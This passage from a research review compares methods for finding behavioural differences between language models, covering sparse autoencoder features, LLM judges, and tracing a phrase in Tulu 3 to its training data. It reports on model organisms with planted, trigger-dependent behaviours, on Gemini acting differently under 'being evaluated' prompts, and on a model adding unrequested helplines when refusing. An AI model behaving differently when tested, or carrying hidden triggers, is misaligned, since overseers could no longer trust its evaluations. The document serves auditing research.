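Kempf and colleagues ran both methods on the Qwen and Gemma model organisms and on two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They found that accuracy and frequency were broadly similar on all three pairs. The judge usually accepted a larger share of the hypotheses from direct reading.

The results varied between model pairs. On the Gemini pair, the only one without a planted behaviour, the SAE's average accuracy was about nine points higher than direct reading's, although the main text describes the two methods as closely matched. On the Gemma pair, the SAE's average frequency was 61.4% and direct reading's was 48.4%, but the SAE's figure is based on 15 hypotheses.

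The acceptance rates seem to contradict the earlier study, in which the SAE's hypotheses passed at least as often. The number of hypotheses requested may explain this. Jiang and colleagues asked for at most ten and told Gemini that it could give fewer, while Kempf and colleagues asked for 40. A longer list has to draw on features with smaller differences, and the judge is more likely to reject hypotheses based on those features.

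#### Interestingness and abstraction

A method could score well on accuracy and frequency by listing trivial differences, so Kempf and colleagues also had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 each rate every hypothesis from 1 to 5 for interestingness and level of abstraction. Interestingness meant how much a practitioner would gain from knowing the hypothesis if it were true. For abstraction, a claim about particular words or punctuation marks should get 1, a claim about how paragraphs are organised 3, and a claim about the model's general way of reasoning or dealing with people 5. The researchers averaged the three models' ratings.

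Neither method produced very interesting hypotheses. Average scores for interest ranged from 1.8 to 2.7, with the SAE slightly ahead on the Qwen pair (2.71 against 2.24). The clearest difference between the methods in the study was in abstraction, where direct reading averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 and the SAE between 2.4 and 3.5.

The interestingness ratings are questionable. For the Qwen model, direct reading produced the hypothesis that it gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, which scored 2.67. The SAE's hypothesis that the model uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful acts scored 4.33. Few practitioners, if any, would learn more from the second hypothesis. The rating instructions favour novelty and specificity, and the detail about connecting words is novel, but it may be an accident of what the features respond to. The SAE's small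 lead on this pair could partly reflect such wording.

Kempf and colleagues point out that a hypothesis can be too abstract to be useful, as "produces better responses" would be. They say a hypothesis should be as abstract as it can be while remaining testable. More abstract wording also adds no evidence that a tendency would appear in other situations. "Gives harmful advice" seems to describe the model's character more than a claim about connecting words does, but the same judge tests both on the same responses, and the abstraction came from the language model that summarised the observations.

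### Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

The most useful example is the comparison between the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a preview from September 2025, because the researchers could check some of the findings without a language model. With both methods, they found that the preview formats its responses more heavily, which had not been documented before.

| Method | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency | Abstraction |
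|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | Preview uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% | 3.0 |
| SAE | Preview uses more table syntax, specifically pipe and hyphen characters | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.33 |
| Direct reading | Preview uses clear headings and distinct sections | 70.0% | 87.4% | 3.0 |
| SAE | Preview uses more section headers and lists | 78.7% | 72.4% | 2.67 |
| Direct reading | Stable version prefers a continuous narrative | 84.6% | 15.6% | 4.33 |
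| SAE | Preview uses more mathematical symbols, units and technical formatting | 78.7% | 18.8% | 2.67 |

In Markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use, the pipe character (|) separates the columns of a table and a row of hyphens separates the header from the rest. The first two hypotheses therefore describe the same behaviour. The direct one is easier to understand, but a programmer can see from the SAE's exactly what to search for.

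Kempf and colleagues did search for tables, and found them in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's, a difference of 13.2 points. The judge's verdicts on the direct hypothesis imply a difference of 0.114 × (2 × 0.965 − 1), or 10.6 points, and those on the SAE's wording imply 8.4 points. The judge underestimated the difference in both cases but got its direction and rough size right, which is reassuring, at least for features of layout.

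They also counted equations in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, and found them in 5.2% of the stable version's responses and 11.1% of the preview's. Only the SAE method produced an explicit hypothesis about this difference. Direct reading produced a related one, that the stable version lacks advanced formatting. The judged difference for the SAE's hypothesis is 10.8 points, nearly twice the 5.9 points in the LaTeX count, probably because the hypothesis also covers units and symbols outside equations.

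Direct reading, by contrast, described the stable version as favouring a continuous narrative. An SAE is less likely to have a feature for narrative because no single character or word marks it. This description might help someone choose between the two versions more than a count of pipe characters would, but it is harder to confirm by searching the text.

Kempf and colleagues tried a third method on this pair, based on the probabilities that each version assigns to possible next tokens. At each position in a response, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the two versions' predictions and divided it by the versions' combined uncertainty. This picks out places where both versions' predictions are fairly certain but different. They then had both versions continue from those places 20 times.

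In a response to a request for an anniversary message, the preview introduced its options with heading marks in all 20 continuations, while the stable version used bold text in all 20. Most of the differences were like this. The method located disagreements very precisely but did not show how the versions treat their users, so the SAE's tendency to pick out small details may be common to methods that start from individual tokens.

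### Why the studies disagree

The two groups overlap. Lisa Dunlap, the first author of VibeCheck, is also an author of the SAE paper, and Neel Nanda is an author of both the SAE paper and the later trial. The groups disagree mostly because they tested different things.

The number of models compared is probably the most important difference between the studies. The SAE's advantages in pass rate and coverage appeared with nine comparison models but disappeared in Jiang and colleagues' two-model comparisons. Kempf and colleagues compared only two models at a time, so the studies largely agree where they overlap.

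An SAE could plausibly do better with many models because it adds up each model's counts across prompts before comparing them, so it never has to judge what is unique on a single prompt. To say what is unique to Grok 4, a language model has to read ten responses to each prompt, find a property that only Grok 4's response has, and then combine its findings across prompts. This is difficult because a property can be unique to Grok 4 on one prompt and common among its rivals on the next.

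Kempf and colleagues also improved the baseline and gave the SAE's reader model the prompts, so both methods differ from their earlier versions. These results don't show how much of the change is due to the 65% rule, the new clustering or the SAE's extra context. To find out, researchers would have to run the old and new versions of each method on the same responses.

Kempf and colleagues also used different measures. They tested hypotheses on new prompts and scored accuracy separately from frequency, so their measures are better for judging whether a hypothesis will hold again, and they don't penalise a behaviour for being rare. But three pairs of models are a small basis for a general conclusion, and two of the pairs were model organisms with large side effects that were easy for either method to find.

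A decisive trial would use ten models, the improved baseline and new prompts for the final check, and would report the full cost, including judging. It should also repeat each method several times. Dunlap and colleagues warn that rerunning VibeCheck can produce different axes and results. A second run of the SAE over the same responses would give identical counts, but Gemini might write different labels and hypotheses from them.

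*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, reports that direct reading matches the SAE on many dimensions and finds more abstract differences. The review takes this from the trial by Kempf and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Choosing the prompts as well

More recent work has moved away from fixed sets of prompts. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, a language model writes its own prompts to investigate how two models differ. Over at most ten turns, it requests several responses from each model, guesses at a difference and tests the guess with further prompts. The researchers instructed it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and ran it from 50 different starting prompts for each pair of models.

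Some of its findings describe when a behaviour occurs, which comparisons over a fixed set of prompts usually leave out. For example, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro often adds suicide helplines when it refuses to explain how to make weapons, whereas Gemini 3 Pro offers them only if the user mentions self-harm. This is more informative than calling one model more cautious, because it identifies the behaviour and the requests that trigger it, and suggests that the extra caution is misplaced. But the researchers only spot-checked such findings, and had another Gemini model select the three most interesting from nearly 50.

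Google DeepMind also planted behaviours that depend on a trigger, such as replying in French to any prompt under 30 words. The agent reported French replies to English prompts of less than about 175 characters, which is close to the real trigger. It was generally better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger. Rare triggers were meant to be harder, because the agent has to come across them by itself. One model switched to British spelling only when the prompt contained spelling errors, and none of the 50 starting prompts contained any. One run on this model instead reported a difference in how the model named itself.

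When the two models were identical, the agent seldom reported a difference. In a separate test with subtler behaviours, such as responses about 10% longer than normal, an agent that could compare two models almost always did better than one that could question only the altered model. This supports using comparison models, regardless of the method used to read the responses.

The agent did not find the Gemma model's assumption about gender either. It reported that in safety-critical situations the original model identifies itself as an AI and states its limits, while the trained model offers support without the disclaimer. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the model organism, whose side effects are more noticeable than its planted behaviour. This is only part of the explanation, because the agent, unlike the earlier methods, could ask about wedding clothes, which brings out the assumption.

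The DeepMind study has no SAE arm, so it can't show whether an SAE would help such an agent. Kempf and colleagues suggest combining SAE features with summaries by a language model to capture both small details and abstract differences. To keep costs down, the SAE could screen many models first, and a language model could then read only the responses on which the most distinctive features fire, together with their prompts. The language model could notice, for example, that a feature for closing invitations fires just as often after clear questions as after ambiguous ones. This method would still miss behaviours that have no feature, so the language model would also have to read some responses chosen at random.

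Another possibility is to replace the fixed dictionary. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests networks that describe an activation in free text instead of as a list of features, and calls them promising for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. Such descriptions aren't limited to predefined entries, but comparing two models this way requires access to their activations, which outsiders don't have for a model like Grok 4.

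## How reliable the features, labels and judges are

A finding such as "Grok 4 asks for clarification more often" depends on four steps. An SAE feature activates on something in the text, and then language models label the feature, combine several labels into a hypothesis, and judge the responses. The judge can expose mistakes from the first three steps, but it can't recover a difference that never became a hypothesis, and no later step corrects the judge's own mistakes.

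### Do the labels fit the features?

Jiang and colleagues tested labels on three collections of 1,000 texts: GPT-5's answers to chat prompts, abstracts of biology papers, and a sample of the Pile, a large, mixed dataset for training language models. They picked 100 features at random from those that fired on more than a tenth of the texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each text and decided whether it had the property the label described, and the researchers compared its decisions with the texts on which the feature fired.

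They summarised the match as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of firings where the judge finds the property) with recall (the share of texts with the property on which the feature fires):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a feature fires on 300 of 1,000 texts, the judge finds the property in 200, and 150 are in both groups. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.6.

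Errors of this size would make a comparison of two models less sensitive but still usable. Suppose a feature fires on a share s of the responses that have the property and a share q of those that don't, and both shares are the same for the two models. The difference in how often the feature fires is then (s − q) times the true difference in how often the property occurs. In the example, s is 0.75 and q is 150/800, or about 0.19, so a true difference of 20 points would appear as about 11. A true difference below about 5 points would not reach the 3-point threshold for selecting features.

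Jiang and colleagues also compared the features of their 70-billion-parameter Llama reader with those of an 8-billion-parameter one. As far as they know, the two SAEs have the same design, dictionary size and kind of training data. When Gemini wrote new labels for each collection, the larger reader's features had a clearly higher median F1 on GPT-5's answers, which resemble the chat data that both SAEs were trained on. On the abstracts and the Pile, the two readers scored about the same. With Goodfire's original labels, the larger reader's scores were similar across the three collections, while the smaller reader's varied more. They conclude that improving F1 will require more fundamental changes to SAEs than using a bigger model.

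Relabelling seems to help most when the examples resemble the texts under study. In a search test, the researchers also found that new labels written from chat data or from the Pile improved results on similar texts. This supports relabelling features using the models' own answers, as the comparison procedure does.

A label can also predict a feature's firings well even when it lists different concepts instead of one property. One label describes concepts related to "millions" or "military" in various languages, and a language model using it was right 87.5% of the time about whether the feature would fire. The feature may just respond to the letters "mil".

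The search test gives a better idea of which behaviours the features capture. The researchers wrote 30 to 50 queries for each of several collections of 10,000 texts, found features whose labels matched each query, and ranked the texts by how strongly those features fired. They compared this with a search that used OpenAI's text embeddings and had a language model expand the query. The scores below are average precision, which is 1 if every relevant text ranks above every irrelevant one.

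| Property | Texts | SAE | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats itself or is stuck in a loop | Chatbot responses | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Contains a disclaimer or warning | The Pile | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Asks the user a question | Chatbot responses | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Is brief | Chatbot responses | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Uses angry or hostile language | The Pile | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Is sexually explicit | The Pile | 0.06 | 0.44 |

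These are among the most extreme results in each collection, and overall the SAE usually matched or beat the alternatives. On chatbot responses, its worst result relative to embeddings was for asking the user a question, which is close to the behaviour reported for Grok 4. The Grok 4 finding doesn't rest on the features alone, because a judge counted the requests. But the SAE's result for questions suggests that the method could overlook another model that asks them.

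The result for brevity probably arises because the best-matching feature's label describes instructions to respond briefly, which are part of the prompt. This fits the method's failure to report how short the answers became in the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice.

### Features that stay silent

Labels come from texts on which a feature fired, so they don't show how often it fails to fire on similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages on which it fired and had GPT-4.1 mini write 10 new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. For example, a feature for watermelons should fire on a new sentence about a watermelon-eating contest.

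The researchers did not give GPT-4.1 mini a label for the feature. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general. A hypothesis based on such a label would also be too general.

In an SAE with about a million entries for Google's Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 features scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability. Most of these fired on more than half of the new passages, but 82 did not, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth. The new passages themselves could have caused these failures, so people rated 62 that had failed to activate their feature, without knowing which kind of passage they were rating. They found 79% indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for passages on which the feature had fired.

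A failure rate of 6% is fairly low, but the researchers tested only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they had sampled. They kept only features that were common and still fired when they cut the text to about ten tokens on either side. A feature that detects a clarifying question may depend on the whole request, so the test probably tends to leave out the features most useful for studying behaviour.

Low sensitivity is less harmful when a property appears several times in an answer, because the feature only has to fire on one instance to detect it. If a feature fires on each instance independently with probability 0.5, it will fire on 87.5% of answers with three instances but only half of those with one. Clarifying questions are easier to miss because they usually appear only once, at the end of an answer.

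Tian and colleagues also found that sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 entries and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. Jiang and colleagues used an SAE close to the smaller size, but it was built for a different model, so these averages may not apply to it.

#### How absorption could hide caution

Some of these failures happen because a specific feature fires in place of a more general one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption. It describes a feature that fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word fires instead.

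The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. The word "short" begins with S, so an accurate dictionary would use two active entries for it, one for "short" and one for "begins with S". Training can instead add the "begins with S" direction to the "short" entry and switch off the general feature on that word. If the two directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, and every dictionary entry has length 1, the penalty is 2λ for two active entries and √2λ (about 1.4λ) for one combined entry. Reconstruction is equally good either way, so the combined entry gives a lower total loss.

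Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE's unit for the general feature stopped firing wherever the specific one was present. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of open ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

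To see what this could do to a comparison, imagine a general feature for warnings and a specific one for advice to see a doctor, which has absorbed the general feature in medical answers. Each model answers 1,000 prompts, and no answer contains more than one warning:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a medical warning | 300 | 50 |
| Answers with another warning | 100 | 150 |
| All answers with a warning | 400 | 200 |
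| Answers on which the general feature fires | 100 | 150 |

Model A warns users twice as often as the other model, but the general feature fires on fewer of A's answers. Someone relying on that feature would conclude that A is less cautious. The judge would reject this hypothesis after reading the answers, but it wouldn't propose the correct one.

The medical feature could still reveal a narrower form of the difference, since it fires 25 percentage points more often for A. But suppose A's 300 extra-specific warnings were spread over 15 subjects, with 20 answers on each and a separate feature for each subject. Even if B never gave such warnings, each feature would differ by only 2 points, so none would reach the threshold and the method would report nothing about A's caution.

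The opposite problem can occur as well. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, study cases in which specific concepts such as apple, banana and pear collapse into a shared direction for fruit, which they also call absorption. In a simplified model with k specific concepts active at once, where α measures how far each departs from the shared direction, they find that the shared direction alone is cheaper when the penalty per active entry exceeds

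λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

The formula compares the loss from encoding every concept separately, λk, with the loss from encoding only the shared direction, λ plus an error of α²k. If an SAE merged apologies, warnings and expressions of doubt into one feature, a model that warned more but apologised less might show no difference in that feature.

### Changing the reader

Jiang and colleagues repeated their tests with known answers using Gemma 2 2B as the reader, with SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 entries and labels from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features. The new readers still identified some of the tones and film genres, but their average scores were notably worse, especially with the smaller SAE. In the test with hidden texts, the larger SAE found some of the odd combinations, but with much more noise. The smaller one found none, probably because it often had no feature for the property.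 For example, none of its labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic".

This repeat changed several things at once, since Gemma 2 2B is smaller than the Llama reader, comes from another developer, and had not been trained to follow instructions. In the search test, a wider dictionary helped more than a larger Gemma model did. This result and the modest gap between the two Llama readers suggest that the dictionary deserves at least as much attention from researchers as the size of the reader. A wider dictionary covers more concepts, but its features tend to be less sensitive and show more absorption.

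The main SAE was trained on chat data, so it suits the study of chatbot answers, but it may be weaker on specialised material such as long legal or scientific documents. The interface's 2,048-token limit makes a comparison most likely to lose long answers to difficult questions, where a careful model might add several qualifications. The SAE is publicly available, so researchers with enough computing power could avoid the limit by running it themselves.

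Goodfire's removal of harmful features matters more when comparing how models handle harmful requests. Suppose one model explains how to make a weapon and another refuses. Without features for dangerous content, the first answer may activate only features for numbered steps and technical vocabulary, and a researcher might conclude that this model gives more structured instructions. The weak search results for hostile and sexually explicit text are consistent with missing features, although they could also be due to differences between the Pile and chat data.

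The gap can't be complete, because Kempf and colleagues did find harmful advice in the Qwen model with this method. How much is missing is also uncertain. Jiang and colleagues cite Goodfire's statement that it removed harmful features, but only as a possible reason for the missing descriptions. Researchers could relabel any features that are still in the SAE but lack descriptions, though this wouldn't recover features that are gone. If harmful features are gone, a comparison that finds no difference in harmful content would be weak evidence that there is none.

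#### Newer alternatives

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives researchers more readers to choose from. It provides SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with dictionaries of about 32,000 to 128,000 entries. All but one of the models are base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants. The exception is Qwen3.5-27B, whose SAEs have about 80,000 entries and cover all 64 layers, so it looks like the closest substitute for the Llama reader. The Qwen team also used SAE features to classify toxic text in several languages, so at least some of the SAEs have features for harmful content. The team trained the SAEs on Alibaba's own pretraining data, which outsiders can't inspect for gaps.

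*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. These SAEs were trained on FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational web pages. The data is easier to inspect, but it presumably contains fewer refusals and offers of further help than chatbot conversations. Google's Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models, is another option.

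Researchers who change readers need to handle special tokens carefully. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), both Gemma Scope releases and Llama Scope, a suite for Llama 3.1 8B, exclude the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Qwen-Scope instead filters out unusually large activations, which in two of its models occur most often at the first token. If researchers included such tokens when applying the SAE, a feature that fired meaninglessly on one of them could count as present in every answer. Changing readers might also lose clues, such as the end marker that seems to have revealed the Gemma model's shorter answers.

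The repeats by Jiang and colleagues show how readers perform when the answer is known, but don't include the Grok 4 comparison. Running the same ten models' answers through the Qwen3.5-27B reader would show which findings depend on Goodfire's dictionary. Different SAEs have different features, so researchers would have to compare the final hypotheses. Any agreement would be more convincing if a separate model wrote and judged those hypotheses.

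### Inconsistent judges

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also inconsistent when assessing the Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues give two of the Gemma model's responses to a request for an article on what to pack for Morocco. Both recommend modest clothing, "especially for women", that covers the shoulders and knees. The judge labelled the first response as assuming a female user, but not the second. Its output described that phrase as suggesting that the user might be female in the first response, and as a cultural consideration for female travellers in the second. Its labels were similarly inconsistent for advice not to walk alone in the dark.

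The two judges that disagreed about the English prompts came from the same model family. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the original model as assuming a female user more often, while the newer Gemini 3 Flash rated the trained model as doing so. An analyst who used only one of them would have had no evidence that the direction of the result depended on the judge.

Judge errors especially distort measurements of rare behaviours. Suppose 30 of 1,000 responses have a property, and the judge flags 90% of them but also flags 5% of the others. It will flag 27 responses correctly and about 49 wrongly. If these false positives are equally common for both models, they cancel on average when researchers subtract one model's rate from the other's, though they still add noise. If one model's style triggers more of them, they create a spurious difference between the models.

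The judge's instructions also affect the numbers. Jiang and colleagues told their judge to say no when unsure. Kempf and colleagues gave theirs four tie-breakers to apply in turn and let it choose neither response only if all four failed, which encourages it to pick a winner in close cases. Their hypothesis that the Gemini preview uses clear headings and sections had a frequency of 87.4% and an accuracy of 70.0%. A judge would produce the same figures if it correctly identified a difference on 35% of prompts and guessed on another 52%. There's no evidence that this happened, but a high frequency alone doesn't show that the behaviour clearly separates the models that often.

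#### One model in three roles

In both studies, Gemini 2.5 Flash relabels the features, summarises them and judges the resulting hypotheses, so one error can easily carry through all three steps. For example, if Gemini misclassifies "Let me know if you'd like more detail" as a request for clarification, it will label a feature that fires on this line as a request for clarification. It will then write a hypothesis that the model asks for clarification, and wrongly find many such requests in the responses.

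If three unrelated models each had a 10% chance of making this mistake, the chance of all three making it would be 0.1%, but it stays at 10% if a single model always interprets the line the same way. The F1 test of new labels has this weakness too, since Gemini both wrote the labels and decided which texts fitted them. A high score could mean that Gemini applies its own interpretation consistently, even where a person would disagree.

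### How to check a judge

Simple text counts avoid the problem because they don't depend on a model's interpretation. Kempf and colleagues used them to confirm the differences in tables and equations. For Grok 4, a researcher could count how often the final paragraph contains "let me know" or "feel free". This would measure the closing formula well, but it wouldn't show whether the user's request was ambiguous.

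Using several judges can help where counting isn't possible. If three judges each make errors on 10% of responses, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be wrong on 2.8%. Judges trained on similar data probably share some errors, which would make the real improvement smaller, so it helps to choose judges from different developers. Kempf and colleagues averaged ratings from three companies' models for interestingness and abstraction, but their accuracy and frequency figures come from Gemini alone. Disagreement between judges is also informative, since it often means the hypothesis is too vague and needs rewording.

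Neither remedy can fully replace human review. Kempf and colleagues call manual verification essential for hypotheses with serious consequences. A person could read a random sample of 100 responses from each model, without knowing which model wrote them or what the judge decided. This would measure an error rate of around 10% to within about 6 points. The person should also see the prompts, at least when the hypothesis concerns clarification or caution.

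The judge needs to be checked on each model separately. In an invented example, Grok 4 and a rival both ask a real clarifying question in 10% of their answers, and the judge recognises all of these. If the judge also wrongly counts 40% of Grok 4's other answers because of their closing lines, but only 5% of the rival's, the measured rates will be 46% for Grok 4 and 14.5% for the rival. Reading a sample of answers from each model would reveal the cause of this 31.5-point difference, which an overall error rate would hide.

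## What it takes to explain a difference: changed prompts, training data and model internals

People might read a sample of answers and confirm that one model asks for clarification more often than its rivals, but still not know why. Comparing released models can't show the cause, because the models differ in almost everything at once, from their training data to the text their developers put before each conversation.

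### Rival causes of a cautious manner

A model may add disclaimers because its training examples contained them. Developers usually train a chatbot on prompts paired with example answers, and if many of those answers end with a disclaimer, the model will probably learn to end its own answers with one.

The habit could also come from preference training, in which the developer rewards the kind of answer that raters chose over an alternative. If raters slightly preferred answers that closed with a polite offer, this training could lead the model to end nearly every answer with one.

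Other possible causes lie outside the weights. A hidden system prompt may tell the model to be careful. The sampling settings also matter, especially the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. A temperature T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that at T = 1, a model reaching the end of an answer always has a 60% chance of starting a closing invitation and a 40% chance of stopping. At T = 0.5, the share of answers with an invitation is 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%. As T approaches zero, it rises to 100%, so temperature alone could make two copies of the same model differ by 40 points.

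A reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its thinking before it answers, might also bring up more things to warn about. Of the two versions of Qwen3-235B, the one with reasoning came closer to Grok 4 on disclaimers. But Alibaba released them as separate models, which may also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Each of these causes calls for a different experiment:

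| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Remove the disclaimers from the examples and retrain | The new model adds fewer disclaimers |
| Preference training | Compare the model just before and just after this stage | Disclaimers become common only afterwards |
| Hidden system prompt | Run the same weights with and without the prompt | Disclaimers depend on the prompt |
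| Sampling settings | Vary the temperature with everything else fixed | The rate of disclaimers changes with it |
| Reasoning mode | Switch reasoning on and off in the same model | Disclaimers are more common with reasoning on |

Outsiders can run the last two experiments on any service that lets users change these settings. System prompts are harder to test. If an outsider tells a model to stop offering further help, the closing lines will probably disappear, but this shows only that an instruction can suppress the habit, not that a hidden instruction produced it. With an open-weight model, researchers can run the model themselves and know exactly what text it receives.

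The first two experiments usually require the developer's cooperation. If the developer used a reward model, a network that predicts which answers raters prefer, it could also test the role of preference training without retraining anything. It could take 500 answers, remove the closing offer from a copy of each, and compare the reward model's scores for the two versions.

Several causes may also be necessary at once. For example, an instruction to be careful in the system prompt might produce disclaimers only if the model was trained on examples of them. Removing either the instruction or the examples would then remove the disclaimers, so it would be pointless to argue about which was the real cause.

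### Changing the prompt

In one comparison, Jiang and colleagues changed the system prompt. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 2,000 programming problems from the APPS dataset with the system prompt "[You are being evaluated]", with "[You are being deployed in production]", and with no system prompt. They then used both the SAE method and direct reading by a language model to compare the answers under each prompt with the answers given without one.

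Both messages made the answers more structured. This table pairs the most similar confirmed hypotheses, with differences in points from the answers given without a message:

| Method | What the answer does more often | "Evaluated" | "Deployed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | States the objective or a plan for reaching it | +23.4 | +17.1 |
| SAE | Works through the problem in explicit steps | +22.3 | +18.2 |
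| SAE | Clarifies or reconsiders the problem, or corrects a naive approach | +18.7 | +13.0 |
| Direct reading | Gives an incomplete solution | +12.6 | +12.5 |
| Direct reading | Traces a worked example step by step | +11.1 | +10.2 |

These differences are too large to be sampling error on 2,000 problems. The weights and problems stayed the same while the message changed, so adding either message caused Gemini to lay out its reasoning more. Comparisons of Grok 4 with its rivals can't support as strong a conclusion about cause.

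It is less clear why the messages had this effect. The message about deployment had a similar effect to the one about testing, which suggests that much of the shift came from something the two share, rather than from Gemini taking more care when it believes it is being tested. Both are short, bracketed statements about the model's situation, and having any system prompt at all may have been enough.

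Testing a neutral message would help show how much of the 22.3-point rise in step-by-step answers came from the mention of evaluation. Suppose "You are being run on a computer" raised the share of such answers by 17 points. The mention of evaluation would then account for only about 5 points of the rise. If the neutral message had no effect, the mention of evaluation could account for the whole rise. It would be better to try several neutral messages, because the wording of any single one may have its own effect.

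The researchers could also compare the "evaluated" answers directly with the "deployed" ones, which would cancel out any effect that the messages share. In the table, the differences for the SAE's hypotheses are 4 to 6 points larger for the evaluation message. This may be a real effect, but the hypotheses for the two messages are worded differently, so the judge was not measuring quite the same thing in both columns. Testing the same hypotheses on all three sets of answers would fix this.

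More structured answers are not necessarily more careful. With either message, the answers were over 12 points more likely to leave the solution incomplete, and some contained no code. Longer explanations may have left less room for the program. The missing code doesn't appear in any of the SAE's confirmed hypotheses, so someone who read only that list might conclude that the messages had improved the answers. Direct reading also suggested that the "evaluated" answers showed a better understanding of the problem and led to correct programs more often, by 3.7 points. However, the judge decided this without seeing the problem, and running the programs would be a much better check.

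Some of the SAE's hypotheses also describe the same sentences at different levels. One is that the "evaluated" answers use the word "The" more when introducing a problem or a formal analysis (18.8 points). The paper's example begins "The problem describes a game", which also counts as restating the problem. The closest entry in its summary table is "provides formal definitions in academic tone", which sounds more like a change of character than a few more sentences beginning with "The" does.

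### Tracing a phrase to its training data

Jiang and colleagues came closer to finding a cause in training when they studied Tulu 3, an open model. Its developers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, on a large public set of prompts with example answers. The researchers ran 10,000 of these prompts and their answers through their reader model and searched for pairs of features that occurred together unusually often.

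They found that features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompts went together with features for hope in the answers. The combination was odd, so they read the examples. Many answers to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct".

A language model that searched the same 10,000 examples didn't report this. It read them in batches of 1,000 and proposed up to ten correlations per batch, a hundred in all. This kind of search was also unreliable in the earlier test with hidden texts. When 1% of the texts were Croatian with many emojis, the model detected the combination in only one of ten batches, although it detected baseball rules written in slang in all ten.

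A correlation in the training data doesn't show that the model learned it. The researchers compared the prompts further and found five properties that seemed to go with the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then wrote new prompts that varied these properties and gave them to Tulu 3. The model wrote the phrase, particularly when the question had several parts and involved a character. It also did so on some programming questions of intermediate difficulty, and less often when a question had a single part and no character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat version of the same base model, never wrote the phrase.

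The researchers also found how the phrase got into the data. The Tulu 3 developers had used another model to generate some of the examples, and their instructions to it included the phrase as part of the required format. It is unclear whether they wanted Tulu 3 to learn it.

Without the training data, this habit would be easy to misread. An SAE comparison might well show that Tulu 3 expresses more doubt about its mathematics than other models do, and a judge would agree, because the sentence does express doubt. But a model that had copied a formatting rule would write the sentence whether or not its answer was right. Researchers could test whether the phrase reflects real uncertainty by comparing how often it accompanies right and wrong answers to problems of the same kind. If the rates are equal, users can't use the phrase to judge whether an answer is right.

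#### How close this comes to a cause

The Tulu 3 study supports two causal claims, though not equally well. One is that certain properties of a prompt make the model more likely to write the phrase. The researchers tested this by varying those properties, so the evidence is direct, as long as the new prompts didn't differ in other ways.

The other claim is that the training examples gave Tulu 3 the habit. The evidence is indirect but strong. The phrase was in the data before the model was trained, the model produces it on similar prompts, and the phrase is unusual enough that coincidence is unlikely. Outsiders have no such evidence for Grok 4's closing invitations because they can't inspect the training data, and polite offers of help are common enough to have come from many places.

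Tulu 3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct share a base model, but different organisations trained them from there, with different examples and preference data. The phrase is absent from Meta's version, so the base model alone can't explain it, but the comparison doesn't show which part of Tulu 3's later training was responsible.

Researchers could test this directly by deleting the sentence from every example, changing nothing else, and training the model again from Llama-3.1-8B. If the examples are the cause, the new model should almost never write the phrase. Researchers should train each version more than once, because two training runs on the same data can differ somewhat by chance.

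Researchers could also use retraining to answer more specific questions. If they moved the sentence from mathematics answers to geography answers, the model should start using it in geography instead. If they kept it in only a tenth of the original examples, they could see how much exposure the model needs to learn the habit. To find out why the habit spread to programming, they could remove the sentence only from examples with several parts. If it then disappeared from programming questions with several parts, but not from simple mathematics questions, the model had learned to associate it with the form of the question as well as the subject.

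The same experiment would be more complicated for caution. Researchers can find and delete a fixed sentence with a simple search, but disclaimers come in many forms, and removing them all would change the answers in other ways. A model might also learn caution from thousands of examples that each contribute a little.

### Comparing the probabilities of words

A model's output probabilities contain more information than the words it produces. If one model has a 10% chance of writing a warning and another has a 1% chance, their probabilities differ even when neither writes one.

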